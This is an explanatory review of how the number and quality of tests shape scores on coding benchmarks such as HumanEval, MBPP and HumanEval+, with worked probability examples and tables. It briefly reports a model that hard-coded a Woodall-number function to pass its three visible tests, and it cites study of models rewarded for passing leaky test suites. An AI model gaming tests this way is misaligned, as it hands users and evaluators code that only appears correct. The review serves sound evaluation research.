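# How the number and quality of tests change scores on code-generation and code-translation benchmarks

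## How a coding benchmark turns test results into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed collection of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. Each problem has a description, which the model receives, and a set of tests, which the benchmark's software runs on the model's code. The main score is the share of problems on which the model's program passes its tests. Code-translation benchmarks work in much the same way, except that the model translates a program from one programming language to another.

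No person reviews the programs, which makes benchmarks cheap to run and repeatable, but the score then depends on the tests as well as the model. If the tests miss a bug, the buggy program counts as a success.

### One problem, from prompt to verdict

Most later benchmarks copied their procedure from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to measure OpenAI's Codex model. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems.

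One of the easier problems asks for a function named `incr_list`. The prompt contains the function's name and argument, a one-line instruction to return the list with every element increased by 1, and two worked examples, the first of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. The model continues the text from there, and a good continuation is a single line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The model would otherwise go on to write more functions, so the software cuts it off at the first sign of one, such as a new `def` or `class`.

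The prompt and continuation together make a complete function. The software runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because the unchecked code could damage the machine or the network. It calls the function on inputs chosen by the benchmark's writers and compares each result with the expected answer. The program passes only if it returns the right value every time without crashing. A single program from the largest Codex model passed `incr_list` with probability 0.9. On a much harder problem, where the function has to unscramble a string that was scrambled in groups of three characters, the probability was 0.005.

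A test case is one input together with the check on the program's output for that input, such as calling `incr_list` on [1, 2, 3] and requiring [2, 3, 4]. The test suite is all the test cases used to judge solutions to one problem. The oracle is whatever supplies the right answer for an input, such as a stored output or another program. That program is often the reference solution, which the benchmark treats as correct.

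A test suite can go wrong in two ways. One is a false pass, where the suite accepts an incorrect program. In HumanEval's problem 58, the program must return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a ChatGPT solution that sorts the common elements and then converts the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. HumanEval's tests accepted the program, but passing in [6, 8, 1] as both lists exposes the mistake.

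A false failure occurs when the test suite rejects a correct program. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. When they reviewed part of the set, they found tests that compared lists where the order of the elements didn't matter, so a program that returned the right elements in a different order would have failed. Reference solutions can be wrong too. The reference solution to HumanEval problem 124, a date checker, rejects 31 December 1999 because it is missing a pair of brackets. If a test had used that date and taken its expected answer from the reference solution, every correct date checker would have failed.

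### Why benchmarks run the program at all

For years, researchers avoided the trouble of running untrusted code by comparing its text with a reference solution, using a metric called BLEU from natural-language translation. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in an output also occur in the reference text, and penalises outputs that are too short. It can score a wrong program high and a correct one low, because the text of a program is a poor guide to its behaviour.

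*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a paper on translating pseudocode into C++, shows how comparing text can reject correct code. `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing when `b` is a boolean, but they don't match as text. The paper instead runs each program against test cases. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite error in code translated from Java to C#. The translation tool had split a constructor call into two pieces, so the result did not compile, but its BLEU score was 0.673 out of 1.

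A year later, *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap using TransCoder, a model that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. Only 3.1% of its C++-to-Java translations were identical to the reference, while 60.9% gave the right outputs. On the paper's own figures, BLEU puts the six language pairs in the same order as the tests do, so its conclusion that BLEU does not correlate well with correctness seems too strong for averages. But BLEU is unreliable for judging individual programs, which a benchmark has to do. When Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of right and wrong Codex programs for the same problem, the two distributions overlapped heavily.

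BLEU can still fail to distinguish code that runs correctly from code that doesn't. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) had a model reconstruct source-like code from 1,024 compiled C programs. For programs compiled without optimisation, the usual version of BLEU averaged 0.77 both for reconstructions that ran correctly and for those that ran incorrectly or crashed.

### One failed test fails the problem

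A program that fails any of its tests usually gets no credit, so one that passes 19 of its 20 test cases scores the same as one that doesn't compile.

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced a benchmark of 10,000 contest-style problems, calls this rule "strict accuracy" and also reports a softer measure, the average share of test cases passed. The two measures differ widely for weak models. In results collected by Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, GPT-Neo, an early open model, passed about 10% of the APPS test cases on average but passed every test for only about 1% of the problems.

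Requiring a program to pass every test fits how people use software, since they need a sorting function to work on empty lists too. Under this rule, adding tests can lower the score for a given set of programs but never raise it, because a program that fails one test still fails no matter how many others it passes.

### pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right program on one try and a wrong one on the next. Benchmarks therefore report pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test of a problem. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes. Kulal and colleagues did this, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of programs, n (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and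 calculate:

pass@k = average over all problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all failed. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a random handful of k programs contains no pass. One minus that is the chance that it contains at least one. (If fewer than k programs failed, no such handful exists and the problem scores 1.)

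Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. If the benchmark has one other problem and all 10 programs for it fail, that problem scores 0 and the benchmark's pass@5 is the average, about 0.46. Calculating pass@5 directly from the 0.3, as 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83 for the first problem instead of 0.92, and Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

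The choice of k greatly affects the score. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. The 70.2% assumes that someone can pick out a passing program from the 100, which in practice would require the tests. The count c includes every program that passes the tests, even if it is incorrect.

### Computational accuracy, the version for translation

In code translation, unlike ordinary code generation, the original program is correct by definition, so it can serve as the oracle. Lachaux and colleagues introduced a measure based on this, called computational accuracy. A translation is correct if it gives the source program's output on every test input, and the score is the share of translations that are correct. Li, Du and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models in Long Code Translation*, write the score as an average over N translations, each worth 1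 if its results match the original's on the whole suite and 0 if they don't. They add that the measure relies on test inputs covering all boundary conditions, which is a strong assumption.

TransCoder's own evaluation differed slightly from the definition. Davis (2020) pointed out in *The test set for the TransCoder system* that it compared each translation with an existing solution in the target language, not with the source program. The existing solution and the source program should agree, because both came from the same exercise on GeeksforGeeks, a programming website.

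Lachaux and colleagues generated 10 random inputs per function, but random inputs can be nearly useless for testing. For example, one function takes a number as a string and checks whether it is divisible by 13. On strings of random letters, the function might return False every time, and then a translation that always returned False would pass. To avoid this, they drew some strings from digits only and some from just 0 and 1, and they checked by hand any function that gave the same output on all 10 inputs.

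Computational accuracy can also be measured over several tries, much like pass@k. TransCoder correctly translated 80.9% of Java functions into C++ when it was allowed one translation per function, and 91.6% when it was allowed 25 and only one had to be correct. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) calls this metric CA@N, where N is the number of translations allowed.

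### Coverage and mutation score

Software engineers have some standard measures of how thorough a test suite is, and a five-line function is enough to show how they work.

```
def ticket_price(age):
    price = 10
    if age > 65:
        price = 5
    return price
```

Suppose people aged 65 and over should pay 5 and everybody else 10. The third line is then wrong, because it has `>` where it needs `>=`. The function still passes a suite of two test cases in which age 70 must give 5 and age 30 must give 10.

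Coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute. Line coverage counts lines, and the test with age 70 executes all five by itself. Branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision. That test takes only the "yes" side of the `if`, so branch coverage is 50% until the test with age 30 adds the "no" side. Method coverage counts the functions or methods that the tests call, here one out of one. The suite therefore has 100% coverage on all three measures but still misses the bug. Both tests run the faulty line, but `>` and `>=` give different results only at exactly 65.

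*Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) describes four steps by which a test exposes a fault. The test has to execute the faulty statement, the statement has to put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state has to reach the output, and the test has to detect the error there. Line and branch coverage measure only the first step. In the ticket example, the tests execute the faulty comparison, but it gives the correct answer at ages 70 and 30, so the program never enters a wrong state.

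The mutation score is the share of deliberately planted bugs that a test suite catches. An engineer copies a correct program, here the ticket function with `>=`, and plants one small bug in each copy. Each buggy copy is called a mutant, and a suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Suppose four mutants change `>=` to `<`, the 10 to 11, the 5 to 6, and `>=` to `>`. The two tests kill all but the last, for a score of 75%. Adding a third test, which checks that age 65 gives 5, raises the score to 100%. No test can kill a mutant that behaves the same as the original program, as happens when `age > 64` replaces `age >= 65` and ages are whole numbers. *Cloud-Based Distributed Mutation Analysis* (2016) leaves these "equivalent mutants" out of the count.

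*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that mutation scores track a test suite's ability to find bugs better than coverage does. But a mutation score's usefulness depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble real ones. In a benchmark, the natural place to plant them is the reference solution, as Liu and colleagues did, and a language model may well make mistakes that look nothing like small slips in that solution.

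### How few tests the first benchmarks had

| Benchmark | Problems | Mean tests per problem | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 9.6 | 7 | 1–105 |
| HumanEval without four tasks checked on random inputs | 160 | 7.3 | – | 1–26 |
| MBPP | 974 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The HumanEval figures come from Liu and colleagues' count. Chen and colleagues reported an average of 7.7 tests per problem, which Paul and colleagues repeat. In the four unusual tasks, one of which is to add two numbers, the suite checks the program on about 100 random inputs. These inputs raise the mean without making the other 160 problems any better tested.

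SPoC took its problems and tests from the contest site Codeforces and had an average of 38.6 test cases per problem, more than HumanEval or MBPP. People wrote new problems and tests for those two benchmarks, and crowdworkers wrote most of MBPP's.

A wrong program can pass all three of a task's tests. One MBPP task is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The character occurs at most twice in each of the three tests, so a program that deletes every occurrence passes, and every solution from Austin and colleagues' best model did this. Another task is to check whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). Its tests use 383, 254 and 200, and only 383 is a Woodall number. The prompt included all three tests, and the model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. Austin and colleagues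 considered such hard-coding very rare.

Neither benchmark is much use for ranking the best models now. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts frontier models at or above 95% on both, although its recent figures are consensus estimates rather than single published results. It attributes most of the remaining error to noise in the datasets. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also finds the gaps between models too narrow to tell them apart. Researchers have since added tests (HumanEval+), translated the problems into other programming languages (MultiPL-E) and built tasks from repairs to real software repositories (SWE-bench). In all of these, a program still has to pass every test to count as correct.

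## What probability theory predicts about weak tests

A wrong program passes a benchmark problem only if every test misses its bug. Simple probability predicts how often this happens and how it affects scores and rankings.

### The chance that a bug survives

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a fraction q of possible inputs, and the benchmark's writers draw n test inputs independently at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − q, so all n miss it with probability (1 − q)^n.

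| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | 3 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests | 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 73% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| q = 0.01 | 97% | 90% | 37% | 0.05% |
| q = 0.001 | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

A program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs passes MBPP's three tests 73% of the time and HumanEval's ten or so tests 35% of the time. It has practically no chance of passing HumanEval+, the strengthened suite that Liu and colleagues built, which averages 764 tests per problem. But a program with a bug that affects one input in a thousand still passes HumanEval+ 47% of the time. If a bug affects a fraction q of inputs, catching it with 95% probability takes about 3/q random tests, which is roughly 3,000 for the one-in-a-thousand bug.

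A bug triggered by only a small fraction of possible inputs may still affect users frequently. For example, a random generator might never produce the empty list, since it is one of infinitely many inputs, but real software handles empty lists often.

### Why related tests do worse and targeted tests do better

The faulty ticket-price function described earlier is wrong only at age 65. If testers draw ages at random from 0 to 99, q is 0.01, and 100 tests miss the bug 37% of the time. A tester who knows that programmers often make mistakes at boundaries would test 65 first and catch the bug.

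Related tests have the opposite effect. If all 100 ages lie between 20 and 40, the tests mostly repeat one another and none of them can find the bug. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) estimates the loss with a formula from survey sampling. If ρ is the average correlation between tests (how strongly one test catching a bug predicts that another will too), then n tests are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 tests are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and no number of tests is equivalent to more than 10. A program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs would pass all 100 tests about 38% of the time, compared with 0.003% if the tests were independent.

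The formula is a rough guide at best, because it matches only the variance in the number of tests that catch the bug, and that variance doesn't determine the probability that none of them do.

Extra random tests can also catch fewer wrong programs than expected for a simpler reason, which is that some programs fail on far more inputs than others. Say half of the wrong programs fail on 19.9% of inputs and the other half on 0.1%, for an average of 10%. With q = 10%, the formula (1 − q)^n predicts that almost no wrong programs pass 100 tests. In fact about 45% pass, nearly all of them from the half that fails on 0.1% of inputs. The early tests remove most of the programs that fail often, and the programs that remain are hard for later tests to catch.

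Ma and colleagues ran random tests against wrong programs that people had submitted to three contest sites, covering 1,840 problems with about 37 wrong submissions each. The share of wrong programs caught levelled off below 100% as the number of tests grew. They attribute this to correlation between tests, but a mix of obvious and subtle bugs would have the same effect. For 23% of the problems from AtCoder, one of the three sites, 50 random tests rejected every known wrong program. Targeting the tests with simple human hints, such as boundary values, raised that to 28%.

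### The measured score

Let s be the share of a model's programs that are really correct, a the false-pass rate and b the false-failure rate. A share 1 − b of the correct programs pass, and so does a share a of the wrong ones. The measured score is therefore:

m = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for the chance that an imperfect checker accepts a model's answer. Anyone who knows a and b can solve the expression for s, the true score.

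*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports on programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest-style problems, with about 30 tests per problem. Of these programs, 40.2% passed every test, and another 19.0% passed three basic tests but failed at least one of the others. If the full suites are right, s is 0.402, and the three basic tests accepted 32% of the wrong programs (19.0/59.8), which is their false-pass rate. A benchmark with only those three tests would have reported a score of 59.2%.

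The equation can also be written as m = a + (1 − a − b)s. A model that gets nothing right scores a, and a perfect model scores 1 − b, so the same suite can overstate the scores of weak models and understate those of strong ones. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a model with a true score of 30% gets 35.5%, and one with a true score of 90% gets 86.5%.

If a and b are the same for two models, the first a cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

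m₁ − m₂ = (1 − a − b)(s₁ − s₂)

In the example, a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 51. The better model stays ahead as long as a + b is less than 1. (If a + b were more than 1, the suite would accept wrong programs more readily than correct ones.)

Even when weak tests leave the order of the models unchanged, they can shrink the gap between scores. A smaller gap is harder to detect because the noise in the scores doesn't shrink in proportion. For a score near 60% on 164 problems, the standard error is about 4 points if we treat the problems as a random sample. A true lead of 5 points that weak tests have cut to 3 could therefore easily disappear by chance.

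### When the weaker model comes out ahead

Apart from luck, a test suite can reverse the ranking of two models only if its error rates differ between them. Suppose two models each write one program for each of 100 problems, and the suite never fails a correct program. Model A's wrong programs tend to crash or give wild answers. Model B's usually handle ordinary inputs but fail on edge cases, so weak tests accept more of Model B's wrong programs.

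| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 70 | 65 |
| Wrong programs | 30 | 35 |
| Measured score if the suite accepts 20% of both models' wrong programs | 76 | 72 |
| Measured score if it accepts 10% of A's and 40% of B's | 73 | 79 |

With equal rates, A's lead falls from 5 points to 4. With unequal rates, B gains 14 points from false passes and A gains only 3, which is more than enough to wipe out A's true lead. In general, when there are no false failures, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one if

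(1 − s_B)a_B − (1 − s_A)a_A > s_A − s_B

or in words, if its extra false passes outnumber the other model's extra correct programs.

False failures can also put A behind B. Suppose the tests require a list order that the problem doesn't specify, and a tenth of A's correct programs return a different order. A's score drops 7 points to 63, below B's 65, even if the suite never accepts a wrong program.

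False-pass rates differ widely between real models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared HumanEval's original tests with HumanEval+ for 17 models. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. More accurate models almost always had higher false-pass rates (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ten models on MBPP showed nearly the same pattern.

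A likely explanation is that strong models' wrong programs are nearly correct. But errors in HumanEval+ may account for part of the difference. If HumanEval+ rejects a few correct programs, those that passed the original tests are counted as false passes, and they make up a larger share of a strong model's failures because it has fewer of them.

This pattern alone doesn't put weak models ahead of strong ones. If GPT-4o's true score were 85% and Vicuna's 10%, false passes would add roughly 5 points to GPT-4o's score and 1 to Vicuna's, so the gap would grow. Reversals are more likely between models of similar strength, where a modest difference in the kinds of mistakes they make can outweigh a small true lead. Experiments that added tests to HumanEval found some reversals.

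### How pass@k magnifies false passes

Under pass@k, the suite has k chances to let a wrong program through. Consider a problem that a model never solves, but where 2% of its wrong programs pass. Its pass@1 is 2%, which is a small error. Its pass@10 is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, and its pass@100 is 87%. (These are averages over many runs. In a run where exactly 4 of 200 programs pass, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a pass@100 of 94%.)

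If a model always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the other half, its true pass@k is 50% at every k. But if 2% of its wrong programs again pass the tests, its measured pass@1 is 51% and its measured pass@100 is about 93%. That increase makes the model appear able to solve many more problems when given more attempts.

Random false failures have little effect on pass@k when k is large. If a model solves a problem half the time and the suite rejects a fifth of its correct programs, 40% of its programs pass instead of 50%, but pass@10 is still 99.4%, against 99.9% with perfect tests. But if the tests reject every correct program, for example because a stored answer is wrong, more attempts help only if one of them produces a false pass.

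### Resampling until the tests pass

Developers can get better code from a weak model through repeated sampling, which means generating programs until one passes the tests and then using that one. A wrong program that passes does more harm here than in a benchmark, because the developer ends up using faulty code.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false passes limit how often this method can produce a correct program, however many attempts the developer makes. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but for a single problem, the chance that a passing program is correct stays at s(1 − b)/m. Suppose a model solves the problem 10% of the time and the suite accepts 5% of its wrong programs, with no false failures. Then 14.5% of its programs pass, and 69% of those are correct. The developer gets a correct program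 55% of the time with up to 10 attempts and 69% of the time with up to 100. No number of attempts would let this model match one that solves the problem 75% of the time on its first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this in practice by selecting programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and judging them with the strengthened suites. They drew at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. One of the faulty programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

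Iyengar's finding that stronger models have higher false-pass rates is compatible with this, although Iyengar presents it as a replication of the earlier paper. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. With the invented true scores used above, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong and only 5% of GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o writes far more correct programs.

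Stroebl and colleagues also found that later attempts are riskier than early ones. That is odd at first sight, since each attempt is a fresh draw. The explanation is that easy problems drop out early, and the problems still open after several failures are mostly ones the model can't do. They model this with two kinds of problem, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model solves easy problems, 58% of the total, 87% of the time, and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Working through the first three attempts gives:

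| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance of a correct program | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a false pass is more likely than a correct program. If a shipped bug does as much harm as a correct program does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. In the paper's experiments on real samples, which counted the harm of a false pass as four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With more attempts, false passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

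The advice to stop early depends on that cost. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct program after up to N attempts at one problem, which in the notation used here is

[s(1 − b)/m] × [1 − (1 − m)^N]

As the number of attempts N grows, the chance of ending up with a correct program rises towards a ceiling and never falls. Extra attempts therefore do harm only if a wrong program is worse than no program. With few attempts, the results are also close to those with perfect tests, because the chance that at least one of N programs is wrong but passes is at most N times a, where a is the chance that a wrong program passes the tests.

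So a trial with few attempts is a poor guide to the highest accuracy that many attempts can reach. On maths questions, Dorner and colleagues showed that two checkers can give the same accuracy with few attempts and very different accuracy with many. Their proof applies to checkers that give a score with an adjustable cut-off. Measuring the checker's errors directly avoids much of the problem. Iyengar did this with a small labelled sample of contest programs and forecast the success rate for up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 points from extending the curve of success rate against number of attempts.

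Whether a false-pass rate is tolerable depends on how often the model is right. A test suite that passes 5% of wrong programs will let through about five wrong programs for every correct one if the model is right in 1% of attempts, but only one for every 180 correct ones if it is right in 90%. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. Favouring problems that looked solvable from a related model's past results raised the share solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%, but almost all of this gain disappeared if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers.

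### Where real suites break the assumptions

These calculations assume that errors are random, but real programs share mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues tested this on pairs of programs written for the same problem. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and the other fails 5, chance predicts one shared failure. They found that 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases. Part of the overlap must come from some tests being harder than others, which is why Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately.

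When models share mistakes, one missing edge case can let through wrong programs from a dozen of them, and adding a test for it can catch all those programs. If the gap affects every model equally, scores rise but the ranking may stay the same. However, Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model shared the most mistakes, so some gaps will favour particular models. To check whether a ranking is sound, researchers need to measure each model's false-pass rate on its own wrong programs. A rate measured on human mistakes may not apply to models.

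A single average for the whole benchmark also hides differences between problems. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems in Stroebl and colleagues' data, more than 10% of the passing programs were wrong, and these poorly tested problems accounted for most of the difference between models. Differences between problems matter most for pass@k, where tests that accept wrong programs inflate scores most on problems the model can't solve.

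Setting the false-failure rate to zero, as Stroebl and colleagues do, is also unsafe. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks for one set of software-revival tasks, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers initially blamed the model. These figures count faulty checks rather than programs, so they don't give values for a and b. They may also exaggerate the imbalance, because people tend to investigate surprising failures but not passes.

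Researchers can't calculate either error rate from a benchmark's own results, because those results don't distinguish false passes from correct solutions or false failures from real bugs. They need a more reliable reference, such as a much larger test suite or a contest site's official tests, and they need to check that reference for mistakes too.

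## Experiments that add tests to short programming problems

The simplest way to find out how many wrong programs a benchmark accepts is to run more tests on the same programs. Liu and colleagues did this for HumanEval in 2023, using software called EvalPlus to create HumanEval+, which has 764 tests per problem. Nearly every score they measured was lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval.

### How EvalPlus makes tests

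Writing hundreds of tests by hand for each of 164 problems would be tedious, and random inputs would rarely suit a function that expects, say, a palindrome. EvalPlus therefore has ChatGPT write a few good inputs and then automatically generates many more from them.

ChatGPT receives the reference solution, some of the existing test inputs and an instruction to come up with interesting new ones. Three prompts of this kind yield about 30 "seed" inputs per problem. EvalPlus then picks an input at random and changes it slightly, in a way that suits its data type. It moves a whole number up or down by 1, removes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats, inserts or alters elements of a list, so [6, 8, 1] might become [6, 8, 2] or [6, 8, 1, 8]. Each valid new input joins the pool, where EvalPlus can pick it and change it again. With a budget of one hour, this produces about 1,000 more inputs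 per problem. Liu and colleagues call this step type-aware mutation. (Unlike the mutations behind a mutation score, these change the inputs and leave the program alone.)

Some of the new inputs will be ones the function was never meant to handle. A function that finds the nth prime number needn't return a sensible result for n = −1, so a test with that input could fail correct programs. Liu and colleagues wrote input contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. These are lines of code, such as `assert n > 0`, that reject invalid inputs.

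EvalPlus uses differential testing, which runs the reference solution and the model's program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. A mistake in the reference solution therefore matters much more than in the original HumanEval, where it mattered only if one of a handful of tests depended on it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions, and they found 18 defects when they compared the old ones with the new. Ten of the old solutions had faulty logic, such as the date checker with the missing brackets, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

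EvalPlus also changed the time limit, from three seconds for a problem's whole test suite to 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer, for each test case. A correct but slow program can therefore fail. The drop in scores from HumanEval to HumanEval+ mostly reflects the extra tests, but some of it may come from stricter timing or repaired answers.

### What the original tests missed in problem 58

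ChatGPT's faulty answer to problem 58, which sorts the two lists' common elements and then turns them into a set, also appears in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of open models. It amounts to this:

```
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The conversion in the last line usually keeps small numbers in sorted order. In the standard Python interpreter, a set of three small whole numbers has eight slots, and each number normally goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by 8. The original tests included cases where the common elements were 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4, which come out sorted when Python reads the slots from first to last. But 8 goes into slot 0, so when both inputs are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

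*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* attributes the miss to the original inputs being too short. Length can't be the only reason, because [6, 8, 1] is shorter than [4, 3, 2, 8], which the original tests used. The values matter more. Thousands of tests would miss this bug if their common elements all lay between 1 and 7, but one test with an 8 in the right place would catch it.

### How far scores fell

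For most of the 26 models, Liu and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). They also generated one program per problem with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. They used only greedy decoding for GPT-4 because of the cost.

The table gives greedy scores for seven of the models. The last column, calculated from those scores, shows how many of each model's wrong programs the original tests accepted, where a program counts as wrong if it fails HumanEval+.

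| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Wrong programs that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 of 94 (16%) |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 1 of 146 (1%) |

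Liu and colleagues found that scores fell by up to 23.1% of their original value under greedy decoding. With random sampling, the largest drops were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. These relative drops are larger than the drops in points. For example, GPT-4 lost 12.2 points, or about 14% of its original score.

The sampled scores also support the earlier calculation that false passes inflate pass@k most when a model can't solve the problem. Vicuna-7B's pass@1 fell by only 0.6 points, from 10.9% to 10.3%, while its pass@100 fell by 7.3 points, from 42.3% to 35.0%. But ChatGPT lost 6.9 points at pass@1 and only 2.9 at pass@100, presumably because it had usually also written a correct program in a hundred tries.

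The extra tests caught wrong programs on problems of every difficulty. The hardest problems for the models required handling several conditions at once, reasoning carefully, covering every case (a prime checker has to handle negative numbers) or writing efficient code.

### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to catch?

Half of GPT-4's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with one in fourteen of StarCoder's. Iyengar found this pattern, which may mean that strong models' wrong programs are nearly correct.

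But the same numbers could arise even if the models made equally subtle mistakes on any given problem. StarCoder failed 116 problems and GPT-4 only 39. If most of the problems GPT-4 failed have an edge case that the original tests leave out, its false-pass rate will be high because of the problems themselves. Separating the two explanations would require comparing wrong programs that different models wrote for the same problem, which can't be done with the totals above.

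Memorisation is another possibility. If a model has seen a faulty reference solution in its training data and reproduces it, the program will pass the original tests and may fail the repaired ones. In a review of flaws in coding benchmarks, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) show ChatGPT repeating an error from HumanEval in December 2023. It's unclear how often this happens.

As with Iyengar's figures, errors in HumanEval+ distort these rates. Bugs that its tests miss make the rates too low, and correct programs that they reject make the rates too high. EvalPlus's changelog lists fixes to the contracts, inputs or answers of nearly 20 HumanEval+ problems after the first release.

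*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies models that learn to code by receiving a reward whenever a program passes weak tests. In one part of the study, stronger tests rejected 2,821 rewarded programs, and the researchers checked each one against written, human-approved rules for its task. They first classified 68.84% of the programs as actually wrong, but after they revised the rules, the share fell to 47.57%. In the remaining cases, the added tests were faulty, the inputs were invalid, the program followed a different convention, or it hit a resource limit.

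That share may not apply to HumanEval+, since a training run can produce many programs for the same faulty task. If half of the programs that only HumanEval+ rejected were correct, GPT-4's false-pass rate would fall from 51% to 34%, ChatGPT's from 27% to 15% and StarCoder's from 7% to 4%, leaving the order unchanged. GPT-4's rate would fall to ChatGPT's 27% only if 13 of GPT-4's 20 supposed false passes were correct programs and all of ChatGPT's were wrong. So the difference between strong and weak models is probably real, but the 51% could easily be much too high.

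Human readers found far fewer false passes. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) collected 557 wrong HumanEval programs from six models, of which only 19 (3.4%) had passed every test and were caught by manual checking. One of these, by GPT-3.5, failed when its input was 0. The mix of models explains some of the gap, but a person can also easily miss a bug like the one in problem 58.

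### Did better tests change the ranking?

Liu and colleagues say that weak tests had put some models in the wrong order. Their main example is Phind-CodeLlama, an open model that trailed ChatGPT by 1.9 points (three problems) on HumanEval and led it by 3.7 points (six problems) on HumanEval+. This fits the condition for a reversal given earlier, because ChatGPT's nine extra false passes outnumbered Phind-CodeLlama's six extra correct programs.

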